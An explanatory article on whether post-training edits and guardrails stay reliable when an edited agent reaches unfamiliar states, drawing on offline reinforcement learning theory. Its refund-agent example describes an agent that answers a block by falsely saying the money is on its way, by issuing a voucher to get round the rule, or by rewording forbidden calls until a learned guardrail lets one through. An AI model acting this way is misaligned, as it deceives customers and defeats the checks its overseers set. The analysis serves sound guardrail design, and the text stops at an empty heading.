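# How reliable are post-training behavioral edits when the edited policy reaches unfamiliar states?

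## What is a post-training behavioral edit, and why does it change the states an agent reaches?

A post-training behavioral edit is a change to a trained AI agent's behavior that doesn't involve retraining it from the beginning. An agent here is a program that acts in steps, such as a robot arm controller, a game player, or a language model that can call tools like a database search or a payment system. Developers edit agents because retraining takes time and money, and sometimes because they no longer have the original data. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (Hossain, Basher and colleagues, 2026) adds an institutional reason, which is that once an organisation has approved a trained system, any change to the system itself may mean approving it again. Even a small edit, such as one rule in a filter, can have larger consequences, because an agent's actions help determine which situations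 it meets next.

### The vocabulary, in one example

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer its customers. The model can send messages, look up orders, check a customer's identity, and issue refunds and vouchers. It usually checks identity before it pays, but sometimes it pays first. The shop's developer puts a guardrail in front of the refund tool instead of retraining the model. The guardrail is a component outside the model that inspects each proposed action and can allow, block or replace it. If the conversation contains no completed identity check, the guardrail blocks the refund, and the model receives the message "refund refused".

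The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by rewarding what they do. A state is everything the agent's choice depends on at one step. For the shop's model, that is the text so far: its instructions, the customer's messages, its own messages and the results of its tool calls. An action is the model's next message or tool call. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that assigns a probability to each action in each state, written π(a | s). The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a language-model agent's policy in this way, as a map from the whole interaction history to the next action. This differs from the usual meaning of "policy" in customer service, which is the company's written rules. The shop's original model is the base policy, and the model together with its guardrail is the edited policy.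 A rollout is one complete conversation, starting with the customer's first message. A reward is a number that scores what happened. The shop might award 1 if the right customer ends up with the right refund and the agent has kept the rules, and 0 otherwise.

Researchers have built test environments much like this shop. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) test customer-service agents on simulated customers and a database of orders that the agent can reach only through its tools. The reward is 1 if the database ends in the single correct condition and the agent has told the customer everything required. They acknowledge that a full score can hide a broken rule, since an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation may still leave the database correct. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) uses a second model much like the guardrail, with instructions to reject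 any call that updates the database before the agent has confirmed who the customer is. This model must allow calls that search for a customer, because the agent cannot confirm anybody's identity without them.

How often a policy visits each state when it runs is its state distribution. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a rollout as a product:

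p(rollout) = d₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Here d₀ gives the probability of each starting state, and T, the environment, gives the probability of each next state after a given state and action. The policy π appears once at every step, so an edit that changes π in a single state changes the probability of every rollout that passes through that state, and how often later states and actions occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used this dependence to analyze policies that learn to copy an expert. They showed that a policy that performs well in the expert's states can still perform poorly in the states it reaches through its own actions, where mistakes can compound.

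Suppose a customer writes to the shop that a kettle arrived broken. Before the edit, the agent looks up the order, issues the refund and tells the customer, and the logs hold thousands of similar conversations. After the edit, the agent still looks up the order, but the refund call returns "refund refused". No log of the base policy contains that message, because nothing in the shop used to produce it. The agent is now in an unfamiliar state, one that is rare or absent in the data on which the policy was trained or the edit was tested. However, a language model's training text presumably includes plenty of refused payments, so a state that is absent from the shop's logs may be less unfamiliar to the model.

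### Where an edit acts

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) classifies methods for adapting a language model by what they change. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations, the network's internal signals as it runs. For agents, a slightly different classification is more useful, because many edits leave the model unchanged. An edit can act in the weights, on the policy's choices at run time, or outside the policy.

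Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples. The shop's developer could have collected conversations in which the agent checks identity first and trained the model on them. This changes some or all of the weights and leaves the tools and the surrounding software alone. A targeted weight edit has a narrower aim, which Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) state formally in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper on editing the ethical choices of language-model agents. The edited model f* should produce the target behavior on a chosen set of inputs and satisfy f*(x) = f(x) on every other input, where f is the model before the edit.

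In *Behavior Uncloning*, for example, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) start from a robot policy that learned from mixed demonstrations and hands over a knife sometimes handle first and sometimes blade first. They train a temporary classifier to tell the two apart and use its signal to push the weights toward handle-first handovers. They apply this push only at moments when the rollout could still end in either handover, because an arm already committed to one motion is more likely to end up moving badly than to switch. They also add a term to the training loss to preserve acceptable behavior. After training, they discard the classifier, and the robot runs as before, at the same speed. Developers still have to check whether an edit meets the goal of leaving all other behavior unchanged. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) reports runs of an edited robot policy on 15 tasks besides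 the one the edit was for.

Edits at run time leave the weights alone and change the choice that comes out. The simplest is re-ranking, in which the policy proposes several actions and a separate scorer picks one. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, blend two sets of probabilities instead. Their agents learned to win text games, often by harmful means, and the edited choice is

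π(a) = (1 − α) · P_base(a) + α · P_classifier(a),

where the classifiers favor actions without the unwanted trait. At α = 0 the base policy decides alone, and at α = 1 the classifiers do. Hossain and colleagues multiply where Mujtaba and colleagues add. They raise the base policy's probability for each action to the power α, multiply it by a second distribution raised to 1 − α, and rescale, so that in their formula a high α keeps the agent close to the base policy.

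The choice between adding and multiplying affects which states the agent can reach. If the base policy gives an action zero probability, multiplication keeps it at zero for any α above 0 (at least when the set of possible actions is finite), while a weighted average can make it positive. So a multiplied policy never enters a state that the base policy had no chance of reaching in the same environment. But an action that the base policy took once in ten thousand runs can still become routine, and the logs will contain almost no data on what happens after it.

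Steering works further inside the network. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the developer computes a direction in advance from contrasting examples, such as harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it helps with, and adds that direction to the model's internal signals as it generates text. The weights don't change. Ostermann and colleagues count this as an advantage because stopping the addition restores the base policy, whereas fine-tuning is hard to undo.

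Edits outside the policy change neither the network's weights nor its probabilities. AWS sells a filter that, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), intercepts the traffic between an agent and its tools and allows or denies each request. A security team can write the rules without touching the agent's code. Systems handle denials differently. OpenAI's *Guardrails* documents a toolkit in which a check on a tool call can let it pass, skip it and return a message, or halt the run. *MENTOR* (2026) returns the passage of the manual that the agent violated, along with a suggested call. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) lets the agent revise and retry up to a fixed limit, after which the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. A guardrail can also hold an action for approval, as in the order-cancellation example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and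 human review*, where the run pauses until someone decides.

Replacing an action is rarer. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a search for the nearest permitted call. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can return 40, if the task allows a smaller amount. So far they have run the search only on recorded denials. In their live tests, the agent receives the broken rule and a hint instead. Added instructions are also outside edits. A new line in the model's standing instructions, such as "always check identity before a refund", leaves the network unchanged, but every later state begins with different text.

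A guardrail leaves the network's own π unchanged and alters T in the product above, whereas changes to weights or run-time choices alter π. For example, the same refund call in the same state used to lead to "refund issued" and now leads to "refund refused". If the state is everything the agent's choice depends on, a blocked agent is in a new state, because it has received the guardrail's feedback. *OSGuard* (2026), which tests guardrails for agents that operate a computer, describes the agent after a block as proposing a revised action from the same state, which is true of the interface but not of the state in this fuller sense.

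### Intended effect and later behavior

People who ask whether an edit works may want to know whether it does what its developer intended in the states it was designed for, or how the agent behaves in the states the edit leads to.

For the shop, the intended effect is that the guardrail blocks every refund that comes before an identity check and allows the rest. The developer can test this on a list of refund calls without running the agent, but she can still get the rule wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule for a refund tool, where refunds must be "limited to $500 or less". The rule as written tests for an amount below 500, so it would deny a refund of exactly $500. This is an error in the intended effect, and a careful reader can find it without running the agent.

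Later behavior is what the agent does after it reads "refund refused", and it can vary even when the guardrail works correctly every time. The agent may ask the customer to confirm their identity and then try again, as the developer hopes. But it may also send the same call ten times, tell the customer that the money is on its way, or issue a voucher for the same amount, since the guardrail covers only refunds. Or it may apologise and end the chat, leaving an honest customer without their money.

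Even a mathematical proof that a guardrail works covers only the intended effect. Sankar and colleagues prove that their guardrail never allows a call that its formal rules forbid, provided that it has access to the true state of the database and that every consequential call passes through it. They say the guarantee "concerns the execution boundary, not the model's reasoning", and they study what agents do after a denial separately. Their setting is similar to the shop's, since a common fault among the calls the guardrail stopped was acting before authenticating the customer or reading the relevant record.

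A rule check can come after an agent has already promised a customer something the rules forbid, as a transcript in *LedgerAgent* (2026) shows. A simulated customer returns a tablet and asks for the refund on a credit card, although the rules require it to go to the gift card that paid for the order or to another gift card on file. The agent agrees and names the sum, $989.70, and the customer says yes. Only then does the software check the proposed refund against the rules and report the violation to the model. The agent must now take back its promise, which remains in the conversation. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model carries its past output forward in its context, while a standard control policy sees only the current state and loses track of its past actions unless the state records them.

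A flawless weight edit raises the same problem. Suppose the developer had fine-tuned the shop's model and met Huang and colleagues' condition exactly, so that the model showed the new behavior where she wanted it and was otherwise unchanged. The agent now asks for identification where it used to pay, and some customers reply that they have lost access to the e-mail address on the account. In those conversations the edited model does exactly what the base model would have done, but that gives little assurance if the base model rarely reached such conversations and nobody checked how it behaved in them.

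The usual measurements differ in which of the two they capture. Huang and colleagues' main score tests the intended effect by checking one scenario at a time for the target behavior. Wang and colleagues count a rollout as a success only if the robot finishes the task and does so acceptably, so either kind of failure lowers the score. *OSGuard* tests the same guardrail both ways. It first scores only the guardrail's verdicts on prepared single actions, then runs full tasks in which the agent receives the guardrail's feedback and has to continue.

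### The link to offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have worked on a similar problem for years. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy acts, observes the reward and adjusts. The offline version uses only a fixed log of what some other policy did, which suits fields such as medicine, where trial and error on patients is unacceptable. Levine and colleagues give the example of a shop's chatbot, similar to the refund agent, that learns from recorded conversations between customers and human staff. To improve on the old policy, the new one must sometimes act differently, and the log doesn't contain what would have happened next. Levine and colleagues call these "what if" questions. They attribute the main difficulty to the gap between the distribution that produced the data and the one the new policy will meet, partly because the new policy visits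 different states. A developer who judges an edited agent from the base policy's logs is in much the same position. Some researchers have already applied these tools to language-model agents. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent's work in these terms, with web pages as observations and searches and clicks as actions.

The resemblance may still be shallow. The best-known failure in offline reinforcement learning is extrapolation error, the error in a learned estimate of future reward for states and actions that the data do not cover. The shop's guardrail does not estimate future reward, so research on extrapolation error may not predict how edited policies fail when they reach unfamiliar states. The field also offers two checks that a developer could run before release. Conservative value estimation deliberately lowers the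 estimate where data are thin, and off-policy evaluation scores one policy using the logs of another. To be useful here, either check would have to give the shop's developer information about the moment after "refund refused" that her present tests do not.

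## How far can a small edit move an agent from familiar states?

Researchers in reinforcement learning have proved limits on how far an edit can move an agent's state distribution, but they can offer only worst cases for what the agent does in the new states.

### Which states to average over

Let π be the base policy and π′ the edited one. J(π) is the total reward that π earns in an average rollout, where a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much as an immediate one. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the true, not estimated, expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions π would choose in s. The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is how much more reward the agent can expect if it takes a once and then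 follows π than if it follows π from the start.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what is now called the performance difference lemma:

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A^π(s, a)], with s drawn from d^π′ and a from π′(· | s).

Here d^π′ is the edited policy's state distribution, with later steps discounted. If each rollout halts with probability 1 − γ at every step, d^π′(s) is the probability that it halts in state s.

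To see why the lemma holds, let the edited policy take the first k steps of a rollout and the base policy take the rest. At k = 0, the base policy takes every step. Raising k by one changes a single choice, in a state the edited policy has reached, and the expected change in reward is the advantage of that choice. Adding up these changes for every k gives the lemma. The lecture notes *Performance Difference Lemma* set the version for tasks of fixed length as an exercise. That version has no discount, and the gain is the sum of the average advantages at each step.

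A test on old logs averages over d^π instead, which can change whether an edit appears to help or hurt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fine-tuned version of the shop's agent gains 0.01 in reward per conversation by asking for identification before paying. It also mishandles customers who have lost access to their e-mail, which loses 0.4 each time. Such cases came up in 1 of 1,000 logged conversations, because the old agent often paid without asking, but they come up in 1 of 20 after the edit. The edit therefore gains 0.01 − 0.0004 = 0.0096 per conversation when averaged over the logs, but loses 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 when averaged over the edited agent's own conversations.

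A guardrail changes the environment T rather than π, so to apply the lemma we can treat "receive a refusal" as an extra action that the base policy never takes and the edited policy takes whenever the model proposes an early refund. In the states that follow, the edited policy behaves exactly as the base model would, so its average advantage there is zero unless the guardrail blocks it again. The guardrail's whole effect then comes from the advantage of the refusal, which depends on how well the base model continues after reading "refund refused", and we can't learn that from the old logs.

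### A limit on the shift

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a limit on how much the state distribution can change:

‖d^π′ − d^π‖₁ ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · E[D(s)], with s drawn from d^π.

The left side is the sum, over all states, of the absolute change in visit frequency. It is 0 if both policies visit each state equally often and 2 if they have no states in common. D(s) is the total variation distance between the policies in state s, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. For example, if both policies either pay at once or ask for identification, and the probability of paying at once is 0.30 under the base policy and 0.29 under the edited policy, the distance is 0.01.

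In a state s that the base policy visits, the chance that the edited policy chooses an action the base policy would not have chosen is at most D(s). The proof allows for the worst case, in which every state after such a departure is different. With discounting, the steps after a departure have a total weight of at most γ/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 arises because the measure counts both the frequency that old states lose and the frequency that new states gain.

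With γ = 0.95, an effective horizon of about twenty steps, and an average distance of 0.01 between the two policies, the limit on the shift is 38 × 0.01 = 0.38. At most half of that, or 19% of the total weight, can move from some states to others. With γ = 0.99, the limit for the same edit is 1.98 out of a possible 2, which rules out almost nothing.

How close a real edit comes to the limit depends on whether the agent returns to familiar states after leaving them. Suppose the base policy never leaves a set of familiar states, and the edited policy has a 1% chance of leaving them at each step. At γ = 0.95, the shift is 0.32 if the agent never returns, which is not far below the limit, but only 0.02 if it always returns after one step.

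The average on the right side is over the base policy's states, so a developer can estimate it from old logs by comparing the probabilities that the two versions of the model assign, without running the edited agent. The proof by Achiam and colleagues uses next-state probabilities, so the same argument covers a guardrail. In that case, D(s) is at most the chance that the guardrail intervenes in state s. If it blocks one in every hundred of the base policy's steps, the limit is again 0.38.

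The limit is probably too pessimistic for language models. An action is a whole message, and small changes add up over its tokens, the word fragments a model writes one at a time. A distance of 0.0001 per token can become 0.01 over 100 tokens, but many of the resulting "new" states will differ from old ones only in wording.

Achiam and colleagues also use the limit to derive a guarantee about reward. The true gain is at least the gain measured on the base policy's states, minus a penalty. Per step, the penalty is 2γm/(1 − γ) times the average distance, where m is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, of the edited policy's choices in any one state. They wanted the guarantee for training, where each update changes the policy slightly in many states. Even there, they found that the penalty would allow only very small updates when γ is close to 1, so in practice they capped the size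 of each update instead.

The guarantee is useless for a narrow edit. Suppose an edit replaces the base policy's action outright in 1% of steps and changes nothing else. A test on old states can show a gain of at most 0.01m per step, while the penalty at γ = 0.95 is 0.38m, so the formula can never certify the edit as an improvement, however good it is.

Blending does little better. Kakade and Langford analyze an update with the same form as Mujtaba and colleagues' weighted average, and show that it improves the policy if the classifiers' choices have a positive average advantage in the base policy's states and the weight α on the classifiers is small enough. But if that average is 0.02 and m is 0.1 (invented figures again), their result guarantees improvement only for α below about 0.006.

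A failed guarantee is not evidence that an edit does harm. These formulas give upper limits on how far the states can move and how much performance could drop as a result, but they don't measure whether a particular agent acts worse in the new states. An agent could spend a fifth of its time in unfamiliar states and handle all of them well.

### How errors compound

For policies that copy an expert, a setting called imitation learning, researchers can put a number on how far mistakes compound. Suppose the learner picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the expert's states, in a task of T steps where each step costs between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length:

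cost(learner) ≤ cost(expert) + T²ε.

Until its first error, the learner is in states the expert would also have reached, so its chance of having erred by any given step is at most the sum of the error rates up to then, which never exceeds Tε. After an error, it may be in a state that no demonstration covers, where each step may add the maximum loss of 1. Over T steps, this adds at most T × Tε. If the learner also erred at rate ε in the states it reached itself, and each error added only 1, the extra loss would be at most Tε. For a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the first bound is 25 and the second is 0.5.

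The quadratic growth can happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each prediction as its next input. One mistake makes the following predictions wrong until another mistake cancels it. By their formula, a 1% error rate produces about 9.4 wrong predictions in 50. That is many more than the 0.5 expected if errors didn't compound, but well under the quadratic bound of 25.

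Ross and colleagues also give a condition for linear growth. If ε is the error rate in the learner's own states, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it. u is a small constant if the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

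Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), makes training match those conditions more closely. The learner first copies the expert's demonstrations. Then it acts, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far and repeats the process. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the trained policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy, chosen in hindsight, over the states from every round. The proof assumes unlimited rollouts in each round and a strongly convex loss, a condition that neural networks generally don't meet. The bound still depends on u because DAgger can't make irreversible mistakes recoverable.

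*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DAgger to agents that repair software. At each turn either a small student model or a larger teacher acts, and the teacher labels every state they visit. The teacher acts less often as training goes on. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best competing method, on-policy distillation. But on-policy distillation also trains the student in states it has reached itself, so the margin doesn't show how much training in such states helps.

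To use DAgger, the shop would run the edited agent, have an experienced employee write the correct reply to each "refund refused", and train the model again. The developer chose a guardrail to avoid this work. She could still collect the conversations and use them only as a test.

### When the growth is milder, or worse

The T²ε bound multiplies the chance of leaving familiar states at some point (at most Tε) by the loss afterwards (at most T). In many tasks, one or both are much smaller. The shop scores a whole conversation 0 or 1, so leaving familiar states can lower the score by at most 1, however many steps remain. A guardrail that steps in during 5% of conversations therefore can't lower the average score by more than 0.05. But a small drop in score can still include serious harm, because the scoring treats a lost customer and an illegal payment as equally bad.

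*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarizes a stronger result by Foster and colleagues from 2024, that the length of the task may do no harm at all if the learner trains with the log-loss. This loss, the usual one for text, penalizes the learner for giving a low probability to the expert's action. The result assumes that the learner can closely match the expert's action probabilities, which is feasible when actions are discrete, as words are. It applies only partly to a guardrail, because a refusal is meant to depart from the base policy's conversations, and more demonstrations of those conversations would not make refusals rarer.

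For continuous actions, such as the forces a robot arm applies, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the learner's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out by themselves. They construct two systems, each with an expert whose actions keep that system stable but would destabilize the other. The demonstrations don't identify which system the learner is controlling, so a learner that copies the expert well risks destabilizing its own system. In their simulation, sending no control signal eventually did better than every learned policy they tried.

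The proof covers any method that learns only from the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning, but only for smooth policies with simple randomness that react to the current state alone. Simchowitz and colleagues show that more complex policies, such as one that commits to several actions at a time, can avoid the problem in their construction, and that sufficiently varied demonstrations also prevent it. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a common argument for committing to several actions, that the robot makes fewer decisions and its errors have fewer chances to compound. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes the same distinction between discrete and continuous settings. This problem is therefore a greater concern for an edit to the knife-handing robot in the work of Wang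 and colleagues than for an edit to the shop's agent.

### The refund example in numbers

All the figures here are invented. Suppose the guardrail blocks a refund in 5% of conversations, and ten steps remain after the point where a block can occur. The agent makes an error in 1% of steps in familiar states and in 30% of steps after a block, and errors at different steps are independent.

If the refusal made no difference, the share of conversations with at least one error in those ten steps would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. After a block it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Overall the share is 0.95 × 9.6% + 0.05 × 97%, about 14%. Other assumptions about what follows a block give different totals:

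| Error rate after a block | Blocked conversations with an error | All conversations with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% at every step | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 30% at the first step, then 1% | 36% | 10.9% |
| 30% at every step | 97% | 13.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 14.1% |

The second row describes an agent that recovers. It is just as likely to make an error when it first reads the refusal, but recovering prevents most of the damage. The last two rows are nearly the same because a 30% error rate makes at least one error almost certain over ten steps. The actual rate would have to be measured by observing agents after real refusals, since the 30% doesn't follow from any theorem. For some agents it may be no higher than 1%.

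The developer's choice of sample also affects whether she can detect harm from refusals. If she reads 100 of the edited agent's conversations picked at random, she should expect about 14 to contain an error, compared with about 10 if refusals did no harm. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. About five of the 100 will contain a block, and if the error rate after a block is 30%, she will probably find an error in each of those conversations.

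## What is extrapolation error, and does an edited policy suffer from it?

Extrapolation error is a wrong value estimate where data are missing. In offline reinforcement learning, it is the usual explanation when a policy trained on a log does worse than the policy that produced the log. Strictly speaking, an edited policy suffers from it only if the edit relies on a learned estimate of how good each action is. The shop's guardrail uses no such estimate, so if the agent goes wrong after "refund refused", the cause is ordinary poor generalization, which follows a different pattern.

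### How the error arises and spreads

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, gave the error its name. Their explanation starts from Q-learning, the method behind many offline algorithms. The learner has a network that outputs an estimate Q(s, a). For each logged step, with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, training moves that estimate toward a target:

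target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The reward comes from the log, but the second term is the network's own estimate of the value of the best next action. The log contains s′, but the maximum is taken over every possible action there, including actions that nobody took. The network still outputs a value for those actions, and without similar data that value can be wrong by any amount.

These errors can go in either direction, but the maximum picks out the ones that are too high. The target then passes the overestimate back to the previous state and action, and later updates pass it further back. Using a network's own estimates as training targets is called bootstrapping. An agent that could act in the environment would try the overrated action, get a poor reward and correct its estimate, but a learner with a fixed log can't try the action.

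In an appendix, Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions. Action a₁ in state s₀ earns a reward of 1 and leads to s₁. Action a₀ in s₁ earns nothing but leads back to s₀, so the best policy alternates between the two. The log contains only these two steps. The learner estimates an action's value by averaging over logged examples of that action. Because it has one example of each, it gives each action the same value in both states. With γ = 0.9, these values are 5.26 for a₁ and 4.74 for a₀, which are correct for the logged steps. But the learner also assigns 5.26 to a₁ in s₁, where a₁ earns nothing and leaves the state unchanged. It therefore chooses a₁ in both states and gets stuck in s₁, even though every logged step was optimal.

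This learner computes its targets only from logged actions, so the error affects its choices but not its training. If the target took the maximum over all actions, the estimate for a₁ would have to satisfy Q = 1 + 0.9Q, which gives 10, nearly twice what any policy can earn. In other cases, the estimates can grow without limit.

Missing data is the main cause of extrapolation error, but not the only one. If outcomes are partly random, a few logged examples give a distorted picture of what usually happens next. Training also gives most weight to steps that are common in the log, which may be rare under the new policy.

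### The original experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. They used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their Q-values. In each of three experiments, one agent collected data and a second agent learned from it without ever acting:

- **Final buffer.** The first agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions, to produce varied data. The second agent then trained on everything the first had stored.
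- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained side by side on the same growing set of data, but only the first one acted.
- **Imitation.** A fully trained agent collected a million steps of expert behavior, and the second agent trained on those.

The second agent did worse than the first in all three. The concurrent result is the most surprising, because the two agents used the same algorithm and data, yet the gap appeared in every trial. The agents differed in whether their own actions had produced the data.

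The critic's estimates were checked against true values, which were computed by running the learner's policy to the end from 100 logged states and actions and adding up the discounted rewards. In all three experiments, the critic's estimates were unstable or diverged from the true values, while the acting agent's estimates stayed stable. Expert data did not help, because the learner soon moved to actions the expert had never taken. The critic rated those actions highly, and the log had no data on them to correct it.

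Results from the proposed remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, support this explanation. The method restricts the policy to actions that resemble the logged ones, plus a small adjustment, and it matched or beat the data-collecting policy in every task. Allowing larger adjustments on the expert data lowered scores and made the value estimates less stable. In two much simpler tasks, where 5,000 random steps covered most situations, plain DDPG learned well from a log.

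Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, measured how much of the damage comes from repeating the maximum during training. Their method first estimates the value of the policy that produced the log, using only logged actions. It takes a maximum once, when the trained agent picks its actions. On Atari games with reduced amounts of data, this led to far less overestimation than double Q-learning, a standard variant designed to counter the upward bias of the maximum. The two methods scored about the same with the full data, but theirs did considerably better with little data. Even one maximum relies on extrapolated values, though, and they got their largest improvement by adding a term that ranks logged actions from successful games above all others.

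### Edits that rely on a learned score

Most edits share only some of these steps:

| Change to the policy | Uses a learned score for actions | Favors high scores | Trains the score on its own estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline Q-learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Re-ranking with a fixed value network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adapting the policy to a fixed critic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blending in a classifier | Yes | Partly | No |
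| Fine-tuning on example conversations | No | No | No |
| Guardrail with a written rule | No | No | No |

Re-ranking is the closest match, since the agent takes whichever proposed action a learned scorer rates highest. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten candidate replies are equally good and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for nine familiar replies and 1 for a tenth, unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar reply then ranks first about 44% of the time instead of 10%, and its score in those cases is too high by about 0.9 on average. So the agent favors the actions with the least reliable scores, even though the scorer has no overall bias.

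Re-ranking doesn't feed these errors back into training, so they can't build on each other as they do in Q-learning. The method of Gulcehre and colleagues also takes a maximum only at run time, which suggests that re-ranking should be much less dangerous than the full training loop. The blend that Mujtaba and colleagues use for their text-game agents is milder still, because the classifiers shift the probabilities but don't decide the action alone. These classifiers predict unwanted traits instead of future reward, so their mistakes aren't extrapolation error by the definition above, but the blend will still favor some actions that the classifiers misjudge.

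Some edits follow a critic further. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, adjust each action as the agent runs:

a ← a + β · ∇ₐQ(s, a).

The gradient ∇ₐQ is the direction in which the critic's estimate rises fastest, β sets the size of the adjustment, and the critic stays fixed. A second version updates the policy's weights toward higher estimates, with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Both edits improved performance on many of the eight tasks, often by a lot, whereas they should have done harm if extrapolation error dominated.

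Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) tried a similar edit in harsher conditions in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*. They trained walking robots in simulation on flat ground, then made them carry loads or walk on slippery or rocky ground. Their simplest method, QMAX, stores recent observations and, every 128 steps, slightly changes the policy's weights so that the critic assigns higher values to the policy's actions. The critic stays fixed, and the robot receives no rewards. They warn that QMAX "may become unstable under severe shifts", since the critic is then rating situations it wasn't trained on.

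Their own results are less alarming. In every condition they tabulate, QMAX did at least as well as leaving the policy alone:

| Robot and condition | No adaptation | QMAX | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 (four legs), rocks up to 10 cm | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Go1 (four legs), 10 kg on the torso | 6.8 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| G1 (humanoid), 5 kg on the torso | 10.0 | 17.4 | 18.5 |

In the worst cases QMAX brought almost no gain, but the robots didn't get worse. TEMPO, the researchers' improved method, stores the observations to which the critic gives the lowest values and trains mostly on those. It also favors actions for which the critic's prediction is more spread out, a sign of uncertainty. Favoring uncertain actions is nearly the opposite of conservative Q-learning, which lowers estimates where data are thin, yet it improved on QMAX in all six conditions where the researchers tested it separately.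 A penalty for leaving the original policy, like the one Park and colleagues use, reduced the gain. With 4 kg on the Go2's lower leg, the score fell from 16.8 without the penalty to 15.6 with the largest one. After four minutes of adaptation, a physical Go2 with weights on its legs improved its average score for following speed commands from 89.8 to 98.7, out of a possible 150, but the researchers didn't run QMAX on the physical robot.

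QMAX probably avoids collapse because each update is tiny and the critic is never retrained on its own estimates. The critic was also trained in simulation while the policy acted, so rewards had already corrected many of the critic's mistakes. A critic trained only on logged data would be riskier to rely on, and Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation may fail if the critic is badly wrong in the new conditions.

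### Edits without a learned score

When the shop's agent reads "refund refused", the base model generates the next message as it would for any other text. It doesn't estimate the future reward of possible replies and pick the one with the highest estimate. The same is true after fine-tuning on example conversations. Such an agent can make bad choices in the new state, but they aren't caused by extrapolation error as Fujimoto and colleagues describe it.

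When an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, errors in uncertain estimates draw it toward unfamiliar actions, and bootstrapping can make those errors grow during training. A developer should expect neither effect from a policy that merely generalizes badly, which may make only mild mistakes or none. The guardrail sends the agent into an unfamiliar state, but the agent has no inflated estimate that would make it seek such states out.

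One part of the analogy survives: for untried actions and for refusals alike, only new data from those situations can reveal a mistake.

Some edits belong in both groups. Wang and colleagues use a classifier to guide edits to the weights of their knife-handing robot, so a mistake in the classifier can end up in the weights even though they later discard the classifier. The same can happen in any fine-tuning that rewards a model for high scores from another model.

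A guardrail can also bring the problem back if it is a learned model and the agent may retry. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 5% of forbidden refund calls, and the agent keeps rewording its request. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The agent needs no value estimate, because retrying selects for the guardrail's mistakes just as maximizing over a critic's value estimates selects for the critic's mistakes. A written rule that requires a completed identity check gives the same answer however the agent words its request.

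### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

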